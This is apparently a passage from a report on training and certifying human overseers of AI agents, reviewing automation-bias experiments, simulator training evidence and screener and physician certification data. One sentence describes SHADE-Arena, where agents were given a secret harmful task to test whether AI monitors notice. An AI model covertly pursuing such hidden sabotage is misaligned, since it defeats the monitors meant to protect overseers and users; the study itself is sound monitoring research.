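How much people check is easier to measure than how many errors they follow, because checking happens all the time and errors are rare. The two are related. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49 per cent. But a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had just opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

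A larger experiment on the same kind of task shows the problem more clearly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, recruited 88 engineering students and admitted only those who passed a test of finding faults by hand. They warned everyone to cross-check the aid. For half the participants, the aid's first diagnosis of the working session was wrong. It then gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

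Of the 44 people who had not seen the aid fail before, nine accepted the last diagnosis (20.4 per cent). Of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start, two did (4.5 per cent). That is a large effect for a single bad experience, but it came almost entirely from the shorter sessions:

| Correct diagnoses before the last, wrong one | No earlier failure: accepted it | Failure at the start: accepted it |
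|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

With so few people in each group, the pattern could easily be chance, or the protection could wear off as the aid goes on being right. Checking did not wear off. In the longer sessions, participants who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and the difference lasted for the whole two hours. The errors that Reichenbach and colleagues recorded in those sessions give much less reason than the checking does to think that an early failure has a lasting benefit.

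The researchers also questioned participants about what they had seen. Of the eleven who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four seem to have looked without properly taking in what was on the screen. Employers who rely on software logs would have trouble detecting this second problem, because a log can show that a supervisor opened a chat but not that the supervisor understood it.

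In the first experiment, 74 per cent of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with only about 12 per cent in the second. One possible reason is the entrance test, since people who can diagnose a fault themselves are better able to doubt the aid. If the test does explain the difference, that would be encouraging for certification. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how the aid carried out repairs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

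Neither experiment provides much evidence about how long the effects of training last. In the first, training and testing took place on the same day. In the second, the early failure occurred during the working session, at most a couple of hours before the later error used to test participants. The results better support starting each shift with a staged failure than sending people on an annual course.

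### Becoming suspicious and becoming discerning

All these error rates come from occasions when the aid was wrong, so they cannot show whether the failures made participants better at telling good advice from bad or only quicker to suspect the aid. A real improvement is quite plausible in the Berlin task, because anyone who checked the readings and understood them could tell whether the aid was right. Many overseers of AI systems have no such readings, and a course could easily make them more suspicious without improving their ability to recognize errors.

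Suppose an overseer stops 60 per cent of faulty actions and 10 per cent of sound ones. After a course made up mostly of stories about AI disasters, the overseer stops 80 per cent of faulty actions and about 24 per cent of sound ones. Sensitivity was 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 before the course and is 0.84 + 0.71 = 1.55 after it, so the course changed little except the response threshold.

| | Before the course | After the course |
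|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 24% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct decisions in an examination where half the actions are faulty | 75% | 78% |
| Correct decisions at work, where 1 action in 20 is faulty | 88.5% | 76.2% |
| Faults caught per 1,000 actions at work | 30 | 40 |
| Needless stops per 1,000 actions at work | 95 | 228 |

After the course, this overseer scores higher on a test where half the actions are faulty, but the share of correct decisions at work falls by 12 percentage points. The overseer catches ten more faults at work but makes 133 more needless stops, or about 13 for each extra fault caught. This is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than 13 times as much harm as a needless stop. Even then, the employer could have got the same result without paying for a course, by telling staff to object more often. To catch 80 per cent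 of faults at the old false-alarm rate, the overseer would need a sensitivity of 2.1.

The calculation assumes that the evidence for faulty and for sound actions follows normal curves of equal width. If this assumption is badly wrong, d′ can change slightly even when only the threshold has moved, so an examiner should not read much into small differences in d′.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) measured both quantities in an experiment on mine detection. Seventy adults from a university community viewed sonar images of the seafloor, half of which contained a mine. An automated aid drew a box around anything it classed as a mine. It raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the mine-free images in one block and 24 per cent in another. The researchers adjusted its miss rate so that its sensitivity,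 meaning its ability to distinguish images with a mine from those without, was the same in both blocks. They told only half of the participants which false-alarm rate to expect.

The uninformed participants became readier to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, while the informed ones kept roughly the same threshold. The information had no effect on sensitivity. Practice may have had more effect. Participants working without the aid judged 70 per cent of images correctly in their first block and 84 per cent in a later one, although nobody told them during those blocks whether they were right. Everyone had the same practice, so there is no unpractised group to compare them with, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that telling overseers a system's error rate will keep their thresholds steadier,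 and that they need practice on examples to tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

### Doctors and lay judges working with language models

A language model's mistakes tend to be hard to see, because a wrong answer can be as fluent and well argued as a right one. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure how far such mistakes mislead physicians who use ChatGPT-4o for diagnosis. The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares doctors who received erroneous recommendations with doctors who received error-free ones. All of the doctors had training in AI and were free to ignore the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the errors still misled the trained physicians.

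The trial is good evidence that AI training does not make doctors immune to bad advice, but it cannot show whether the training helped, because researchers randomized only the advice, not the training. Untrained doctors given the same errors might have done far worse, or no worse. To find out, researchers would have to assign the training at random too, then give both correct and faulty advice to trained and untrained doctors.

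Correct advice matters in such a trial because doctors can also rely on AI too little. Sánchez describes another randomised trial, in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Some of the doctors with access probably saw good advice and rejected it, while others may not have known what to ask. A course that focused on the model's errors could lead doctors to reject more good advice, and a study that measured only how often they followed bad advice would record that as progress. The same applies to newer lessons such as the one in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the strengths and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot.

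One can give people a procedure that counteracts a bias instead of teaching them about it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested two simple procedures on people who judged a language model's answers in subjects they were not experts in. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and participants had some reason to believe the model because the researchers told them it was right most of the time.

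In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers. The model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, got 75 per cent of such questions right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing the question with it, and the other half went straight to the discussion. Reading both sides improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong but gave no overall advantage. This can easily happen when a model is right three times out of four, because a loss of three percentage points on the questions it got right cancels a gain of nine points on those it got wrong. Whether the procedure is worth using depends, as with the suspicious overseer, on the relative harm of accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

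In the second study, participants received long answers from the model and could research them online. One group also had guidance from the model on how to do the research. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. Overseers who check an answer without knowing the subject may mostly find reasons to agree with it, so advising them to check for themselves may be less safe than it sounds.

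Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the earlier success may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That works as long as people can answer questions the model gets wrong. The Taobao supervisors might therefore benefit more from knowing orders and refunds thoroughly than from a course on how language models work. This is a guess, because the experiments tested procedures and not training, but a deployer could test it fairly cheaply.

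### What experience and selection can explain

People who oversee AI for a living might resist bad advice better than the general public because of their personal traits or experience. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists of different seniority read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. According to Sánchez's review of the study, accuracy fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists became less accurate, though their accuracy fell less than that of the others.

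Experience therefore seems to protect people somewhat. Senior radiologists have read more images, with and without software, but they have also stayed in a profession that others left, and they may be more confident about disagreeing with anyone. The study cannot separate these explanations because twenty years of practice cannot be assigned at random. Even if the practice itself helps, a two-day course might not provide the same benefit.

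*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a comparison of military cadets with civilians, has a similar problem. It surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The task measures both automation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it deserves trust.

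The cadets were less prone to these distortions and trusted the algorithm more appropriately than the civilians did. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about working with machines, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably explains the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The academy selects its students, who expect to use such systems in combat and so have unusually strong reasons to think about them. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, and those who did may have been the more diligent ones. The civilians answered earlier, when people had less experience of AI, and came from nine countries, not just the United States. Comparing cadets before and after the AI part of their course would rule out several of these alternative explanations, and teaching that part a term earlier to a randomly chosen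 half of them would rule out nearly all.

If selection explains most of the cadets' advantage, a certification exam could still be useful because it would identify people who are good at the job, but the course leading up to it would be largely a waste of time.

### Whether people can do the job at all

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, would probably see much of this as confirmation of his view. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that such policies fail because people cannot do the oversight the policies assign them. It also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the overseer may then take the blame for it. If Green is right, certifying overseers could increase the harm by making that promise more credible.

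The results with language models support his view, as does some broader evidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person usually reduced performance when the AI was the better of the two, but when the person was better, the two together did better than either alone. Oversight may therefore make sense mainly where the overseer has knowledge that the system lacks.

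People can also be more accurate with AI in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, in which AI-supported screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard reading by two radiologists. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women, so the gain did not come from a lower threshold for flagging cancer. But the trial compared two ways of organising screening, and does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, which is the ability Green doubts.

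The best evidence against his claim comes from an experiment in Berlin. Most of the students who had practised on two staged failures and received some feedback noticed when the aid missed a fault, while most of those who had only been warned did not. If an afternoon's practice makes that much difference, "cannot" is too strong. However, the students had independent readings that showed whether the aid was right, knew how to interpret them, and had practised on the same type of failure earlier that day. The case for training is much weaker without those conditions, and even with them, most of the students were fooled when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

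Green's own cases are government decisions, where the first of those conditions is often missing. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the correct, unbiased outcome of many oversight decisions is difficult or impossible to identify. When an algorithm recommends refusing someone a benefit, the official may have nothing like a tank gauge to check, and the trainer may not know the right answer either. It is hard to see how anyone could then stage failures or know whether the training had worked. The reply is stronger for an overseer who can look up whether a refund was due or whether a dose exceeded the limit.

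Changing the information overseers see may be a better use of resources than training them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a reminder of the model's usual accuracy, together with colour-coded signals of confidence in each recommendation, in a trial of 72 physicians who already had AI training. Such signals can help only if they are reliable, but unlike a course, they reach doctors while they are making a decision.

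Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, but he does not want to abolish it everywhere. A deployer with a task whose results can be checked could meet that demand by choosing at random which overseers take the course first, then inserting several types of faults into everyone's ordinary work some months later. If the trained group stopped more of the faults without stopping more of the sound actions, his objection would be much weaker for that job.

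## Experiments on simulator training

The Berlin students practised and took their test on the same simulation, so the experiments did not show whether the practice would have helped them with a real spacecraft. A simulator is worth an employer's money only if some of the improvement transfers to the job. Aviation researchers have measured transfer since about 1950, and medical researchers have now published many studies of it too.

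A simulator lets trainees practise handling events that are too rare or too harmful to learn from on the job, such as an engine failure on take-off or an AI agent that refunds the wrong customer. The trainer can repeat an event, vary it and tell the trainee straight away what they missed. Overseers seldom get such feedback at work, where a fault they let through may be discovered weeks later or never. In a simulator they can learn procedures, learn what faults look like and practise taking over. It is harder to teach them to stay alert through months when almost nothing goes wrong.

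### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio, which is the real-job training time that a simulator saves, divided by the time spent in the simulator:

ratio = (real hours needed without the simulator − real hours needed after it) ÷ simulator hours

If trainees need 10 hours on the job without a simulator, and 7 hours after spending 5 hours in one, the ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 5 = 0.6. They train for 12 hours in total instead of 10, so the simulator saves money only if an hour in it costs less than 60 per cent as much as an hour on the job. Military flight simulators easily meet this condition. Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, put their operating cost at 5 to 20 per cent of that of aircraft, although a buyer also has to count the purchase price.

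The first hours in a simulator tend to save the most flight time. Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, randomly assigned beginners at the University of Illinois to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer, alongside lessons in a light aircraft. They recorded how many flight hours the successful students needed to pass the final check.

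| Trainer hours | Average flight hours to pass | Flight hours saved | Ratio over all trainer hours | Ratio for the added trainer hours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | | | |
| 3 | 40.3 | 5.2 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 6.8 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 7.5 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

With an instructor, the trainer cost $16 an hour and the aircraft $22, so another hour in the trainer paid for itself only if it saved at least 0.73 of a flight hour. The savings from each added hour fell below that level between the fourth and fifth hours. Three hours in the trainer cost $48 and saved about $114 of flying, while 11 hours cost $176 and saved about $165.

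These figures are uncertain. They leave out students who failed, and 13 of 14 students passed in the 3-hour group, compared with 10 of 17 in the 11-hour group. Both that gap and some of the savings could be due to chance. When Povenmire and Roscoe instead estimated when each student's flying reached a fixed standard, the average savings were similar, but the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. Three years earlier, 11 hours in the same type of trainer had saved 11 flight hours, compared with about 7 on the same kind of measure in 1972. The two researchers suspect that the instructors had lost patience with machines that kept breaking down. The ratio therefore reflects the whole course, including its instructors, and a buyer may not get the same figure from the same machine.

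For an AI overseer, the real hours would be the supervised live work a trainee needs before reaching a set sensitivity. Wages make up most of the cost of both live work and simulator training, so an hour of live work costs little more, and the main saving would come from mistakes that never reach a customer. The ratio also becomes hard to interpret when failures are rare. A supervisor who sees 100 chats a day, from an agent that makes a serious error once in 2,000 chats, would need about 200 working days to see ten such errors. A simulator could stage ten in an afternoon. The ratio would then be very large, but only because live work presents so few errors to learn from. A more useful measure is the trained overseer's hit and false-alarm rates at work some months later.

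### Pooled results from aviation and medicine

In 1992, Hays and colleagues reviewed 247 publications on flight simulators and found 26 experiments that reported enough detail to combine. Nineteen of these were on jet pilots, and more than 90 per cent of their comparisons favoured training in both a simulator and an aircraft over training in an aircraft alone, according to *Simulation-Based Training*, a trade-press article in Chief Learning Officer. This shows how consistent the benefit was, but not how large. The other seven experiments, on helicopters, found almost no difference. In *Fidelity Requirements for Army Aviation Training Devices*, Stewart, Johnson and Howse (2008) attribute this mainly to the small number of studies.

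Medical researchers have measured how simulator training affects work with real patients. In 2011, Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of medical simulation. Compared with no training, simulation improved scores on knowledge tests by about 1.2 standard deviations and skills shown in a training setting by about 1.1. (An improvement of 1.0 would lift an average performer to about the 84th percentile.) The gains were smaller with real patients, at about 0.8 for clinicians' behavior and 0.5 for patients' outcomes.

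An effect of 0.5 on patients is substantial, but it is less than half the effect on test scores. This difference doesn't show that a fixed share of learning is lost between training and the ward, because different studies measured the different outcomes, and few followed patients. Most of the studies also tested a single group before and after training, which tends to exaggerate a course's effect.

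Simulation also did better than traditional clinical training, a tougher comparison, when McGaghie and colleagues (2011) pooled 14 studies. The simulator courses used deliberate practice, in which trainees repeat a task with feedback until they reach a set standard, and their trainees did better on the specific skills tested. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite this result when they suggest that designed exercises could replace the checking practice people lose once AI does the routine work. They add that someone would have to establish, task by task, whether the exercises cover the same range of cases as the work did. This is a serious reservation for AI overseers because, unlike a doctor practising catheter insertion, they often have to discover that there is a task to do.

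### Realism of the machine and realism of the decisions

In a review for the US Army, Stewart and colleagues argue that the training method matters more than how closely the simulator copies the aircraft. They found little support for the assumption, which simulator buyers often make, that a closer copy will train people better.

Stewart and colleagues' best example is a trainer for refuelling a B-52 bomber in the air. It had a detailed cockpit on a moving platform and was very realistic for its time, around 1980. At first, pilots received a fixed five or seven sessions, which made almost no overall difference to their performance in the air. The researcher in charge then changed the rule, so that each pilot continued until he had held contact with the tanker for three minutes without an error. Copilots training to become aircraft commanders then needed 40 per cent fewer flights to become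 proficient. The account rests partly on what the researcher told Stewart and colleagues years later, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But both courses used the same trainer, and a certificate based on simulator hours would not have distinguished between them.

The US Air Force applied the same principle to crews of a special-operations helicopter. Trainees learned each subsystem on the simplest device that could teach it, and had to show proficiency before moving on. They then combined the skills in a full simulator. The course replaced 18 flights with 12 simulator sessions and 3 flights, so each session saved an average of 1.25 flights, not counting time on the simpler devices.

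When the simulators were out of service for maintenance, some crews trained only in the aircraft. They later needed 50 to 60 flight hours to qualify for combat, compared with 20 for crews who had used the simulators, though they handled the helicopter itself better because they had flown it more. The difference in hours is hard to dismiss, even though nobody assigned crews to the two groups at random and some of the evidence comes from the opinions of training staff at the crews' new units.

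Some kinds of realism contribute very little. Stewart and colleagues found no evidence that a moving platform improves later performance in the aircraft, even though it can improve performance in the simulator. Together, seven experiments with fixed-wing pilots suggest a benefit of 0.16 standard deviations, which is small for such an expensive feature. Beginners may even learn better from a plain device that shows only the cues they need, while experienced pilots refreshing their skills probably benefit from more detail. Stewart and colleagues admit that this idea has more theory than data behind it. They think full realism is justified for emergencies, because the pilot has to diagnose the problem from whatever the cockpit shows.

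AI overseers work at a screen, so a simulator can easily look like the job by using the same software. The decisions are much harder to reproduce. Trainees need the same evidence they would have at work, with the same gaps, while other customers wait. They also need a reason to worry about needless stops as well as missed faults. A perfect copy of Taobao's interface would teach very little of the job if every fault were obvious. Trainees might well enjoy it anyway, which could mislead buyers, who often have only pilots' opinions to rely on when choosing flight simulators.

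### Rehearsed and unexpected emergencies

Even a realistic simulator can be too predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator of that aircraft. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* lists the events as a stall, an engine failure on take-off and a sudden change of wind near the ground. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reports in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) that all 18 pilots responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in routine training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

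Casner and his colleagues blame the drills, in which pilots know what is coming and when, so they practise the response without having to recognise the problem. Surprise may also impair people however well they have trained, in which case better drills would close only part of the gap. These were qualified pilots, and all of them would have scored full marks on a test made up of the familiar versions.

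An experiment in a research simulator at Delft, in the Netherlands, tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots each practised 14 runs with a failed engine or rudder in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft, a type most of them hardly knew. Half of them heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated one kind of failure before starting on the next. The other half faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing and wind, and in every second run they knew only that something would go wrong.

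All the pilots then faced a combination of problems that none of them had practised. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, so they had to work out how to land. Pilots whose practice had been unpredictable understood and handled the situation better. They did no better in a separate test with a faulty airspeed indicator, which was unrelated to their practice. The varied training apparently helped them apply familiar principles to a new situation, but there is no sign that it made them better at coping with surprises in general. This suggests that varied practice with wrong refunds would help an AI overseer deal with unusual wrong refunds, but might not help with a privacy leak.

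The experiment was small, and the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience. The test took place in the simulator soon after practice, so it is weak evidence of how well the training transfers to real flying. But the pilots who did better on the test had taken longer to identify failures during practice. An organisation that judges a course by trainees' performance during practice could therefore choose the worse course, and a training provider that wants good marks has a reason to keep its drills predictable.

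The pace of training may also matter. In *Negative transfer of training*, an experiment on stall recovery, pilots trained either with stalls they could take at their own pace or with stalls that kept developing. The second group tended to recognise stalls better. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers see a possible hazard in practising at one's own pace for events that can't be paused. Pausing a recorded chat to discuss it probably suits the start of a course for AI overseers but not the end.

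### Practising on many faults for a job with few

Staging many faults saves time but gives trainees a false idea of how often faults will occur on the job. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

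A good part of this is a change in the response threshold, and some change is reasonable. When faults are rare, a suspicious-looking action is more likely to be a sound one that happens to look odd. If p is the share of actions that are faulty, an overseer does the least harm by intervening when

(probability of this evidence if the action is faulty) ÷ (probability of this evidence if it is sound) > (1 − p)/p × (harm of a needless stop ÷ harm of a miss)

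If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the right-hand side is 1 when half of the actions are faulty and 99 when one in a hundred is, so the evidence must be far stronger in the second case. The table applies the formula to an overseer whose sensitivity stays at 2.0.

| Share of actions that are faulty | Faults caught | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
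| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

An overseer who catches 84 per cent of faults in the simulator could thus catch 10 per cent at work without becoming worse at telling good actions from bad. People usually shift their threshold less than the formula recommends, so the real fall would probably be smaller. If a missed fault did 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, the best threshold for the 1 per cent case would catch 58 per cent of faults and stop 3.6 per cent of sound actions. An overseer who instead kept the simulator threshold at work would still catch 84 per cent of faults, but would needlessly stop about 157 of every 1,000 actions.

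Rarity can also affect how carefully people look, which the calculation leaves out. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe research in which people's minds wandered more when the signals they were waiting for were rare. In one simulator study, pilots thought about unrelated matters more often when the automation did more and they were not interacting with it. Gouraud and colleagues also note that people who operate systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure. A simulator that presents a failure every few minutes gives them no practice at staying attentive or judging the chance of failure when failures are rare.

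One answer is to divide the course into two parts. Trainees could first see many faults, with immediate feedback, to build their sensitivity. They could then learn how rare faults are on the job and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and work through long sessions with faults at that rate. The second part is slow, because at one fault in 200 actions and 15 seconds per action, presenting ten faults takes more than eight hours. Employers may therefore have to continue the practice during live work, as airports do when they add images of fictional weapons to the X-rays of bags that screeners inspect.

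### How to build a simulator for AI overseers

Most parts of such a simulator exist, but no published trial seems to combine them and measure how well overseers later perform at work. The proposed design below uses the Taobao supervisors as an example.

The deployer would start with recorded runs of the agent, including many routine ones. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 11,000 supervised chats, along with who took over and why, so at least some deployers have such recordings. After removing personal details, staff would mark each of the agent's actions as sound or faulty. They could settle many cases by checking order records, for example to see whether a refund was due. For cases that depend on judgement, two experienced supervisors could mark the chat separately. If they disagreed, trainers could use the case for discussion but leave it out of the score.

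The deployer would then add staged failures. It could edit a recording, for example by changing a delivery date so that the refund the agent promised is no longer due. It could also run a copy of the agent with a fault in its instructions or input data. Researchers already use similar methods to test AI systems. Chen and colleagues planted errors in restaurant recommendations. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave agents a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one to see whether AI monitors would notice. Trainees may learn to spot the editing in altered recordings, but making harmless edits to chats without failures would reduce this risk.

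A recording is no longer enough once the trainee steps in, because the real customer never saw the trainee's message. A language model could then play the customer, while the trainee works on a copy of the order database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues built something similar in *τ-bench* (2024), in which one model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, another handles the request, and software checks whether the database ends up as it should. They designed it to test agents, and it might work less well for training people. On Taobao, the costliest takeovers came when customers were already frustrated, and a model playing an angry customer may be too polite or too easily calmed. The chat before the takeover, where the supervisor has to notice the frustration, can still come from a real recording.

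Trainees would use the live interface, connected to the copy, with about three other conversations open and the usual algorithm flagging chats. The flags should sometimes be wrong or missing. Trainers would stage each important type of fault, as the Berlin results suggest. They would vary its form and give no warning of it. They should also keep a few types out of the course and use them only in the examination, to test whether trainees can catch faults they haven't practised on.

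The score would cover the trainee's hits and false alarms for each type of fault, how quickly they noticed faults, and how well they finished the chats they took over. To estimate how well the training transfers, the deployer would have to compare these scores with performance on staged failures in live work, a step that most simulator projects in aviation left out.

It would be easier to start with developers who approve or refuse a coding agent's actions. A recorded request, with the code and conversation that led to it, contains most of the information the developer would have had. Each decision can be scored separately, so the experiment doesn't need a simulated customer. Old requests are also easy to collect, and replaying a few hundred at a realistic pace would show whether a developer had stopped reading them.

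## Records of certified staff at work

A simulator score is useful only if people who score well also do better at work. There seem to be no published records comparing certified AI overseers with uncertified ones, but researchers have found that airport screeners, hospital doctors and new drivers with better test results tended to perform better afterwards.

This could happen for at least three reasons. People may have learned something from training for the test. The test may have picked out people who were already able. Or good employers, with better equipment and calmer shifts, may hire people with good test results, who then do well there whatever they know. As with the West Point cadets, a test that only identifies able people could still help an employer hire, but would not justify paying for a course. If the link comes entirely from good employers, the certificate would not help with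 hiring either.

### Airport screeners

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that almost never appear, which makes their job one of the closest to overseeing an AI system. In the European Union they need a certificate that meets standards set by a national authority. Authorities can test them with the X-Ray CAT, which covers guns, knives, home-made bombs and other prohibited items. CASRA's *Competency assessment test for X-ray screeners* (2019), the test maker's own datasheet, reports an internal consistency above 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. People who do well on some of the images therefore tend to do well on the others, but that score consistency does not show that they find weapons at work.

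Many screeners also train regularly on a computer program that adapts to each person's weaknesses, often for about 20 minutes a week. In a four-year study of 5,717 screeners, yearly X-Ray CAT scores improved strongly with this training. Part of the analysis compared the same people over time, so better hiring cannot explain the whole improvement. However, the test resembles the training, and the screeners who trained most may also have been the most motivated.

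Some of the skill is probably easier to teach than the rest. Hofer and Schwaninger expect knowledge of what prohibited items look like on an X-ray to depend heavily on training. They attribute the ability to cope with cluttered bags, overlapping objects and odd angles more to aptitude. Experienced screeners outscore novices on tests of both, but by much less on the aptitude test. Airports can give the aptitude test to applicants before any training. It has 256 images, half of them containing a gun or a knife (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT*). Taobao supervisors can clearly be taught refund rules, but noticing that one of three conversations is going badly may depend more on the person.

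Airports also use threat image projection to test screeners during live work. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag. A message also appears when the screener misses a fictional item, as Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005). EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on that rate.

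Screeners at one airport considered about a third of the inserted images unrealistic. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, therefore checked whether hit rates on these images predict how well screeners detect real weapons. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests on about 470 of these screeners by sending people through with real prohibited items in their bags.

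Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. A screener whose hit rate on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise 79 per cent to about 85 per cent. The analysis controlled for the type of item, how hard it was to see, the checkpoint and the type of machine. All the screeners worked at one airport, so differences between employers cannot explain the result. Earlier evidence was mixed, with a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

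This is the best evidence from any of the three jobs that staged failures in live work measure something real. However, neither the inserted images nor the covert tests measured false alarms, a gap that matters for AI. A screener who presses the button at the slightest doubt will catch more fictional weapons and more real ones, so some of the link may reflect readiness to press the button rather than ability to tell weapons from harmless items. The analysis also did not separate the effects of training, experience and aptitude. Two of the four researchers work for CASRA as well as for a university, so a replication by people with no connection to test makers would be welcome.

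A deployer of AI agents could close the gap more easily than an airport can, because it has a record of each intervention and can often check afterwards whether it was needed. The airport's system did not separate false alarms from bags rejected for an oversized bottle of shampoo. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only fictional threats may take the message that no image was inserted to mean that the bag is safe. Supervisors of AI agents could make the same mistake if every serious fault they had seen was staged. Frequent covert tests reduce this risk, because screeners then expect threats other than the inserted images.

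### Hospital doctors

Gray and colleagues (2024) compared examination scores with patients' outcomes for 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating people staying in hospital. The doctors had taken the initial certification examination of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), and their patients were covered by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter had a seven-day death rate 8.0 per cent lower than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 13.0 per cent). Their seven-day readmission rate was 9.3 per cent lower, and their 30-day death rate was 3.5 per cent lower. High-scoring doctors also consulted specialists slightly more often, so part of their advantage may have come from knowing when to ask for help.

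The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for their experience and their patients' characteristics, according to a summary in AAHPM's *In Other News*, a research digest for palliative-care doctors. The result therefore cannot owe much to better hospitals hiring better-certified doctors. Hospitals might give their strongest doctors easier patients, or equally the hardest ones.

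A later study, described in ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025), repeated the comparison with ABIM's continuing knowledge assessment. It covered more than 4,000 physicians and more than 260,000 hospital stays, and also compared doctors within the same hospital. Seven-day deaths were again 8 per cent lower among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter than among those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, gives the difference as 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays.

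Gray works for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its tests matter. The findings are still fairly persuasive, because the studies measure deaths and compare colleagues with each other. They suggest that a written test can identify better practitioners even when it contains no practical exercise. But doctors use medical knowledge in almost every decision, whereas an overseer can know all the rules and still fail to look at the right chat. Both studies compare high scorers with low scorers, so they do not show how certified doctors compare with uncertified ones, or whether studying for the examination made anyone better.

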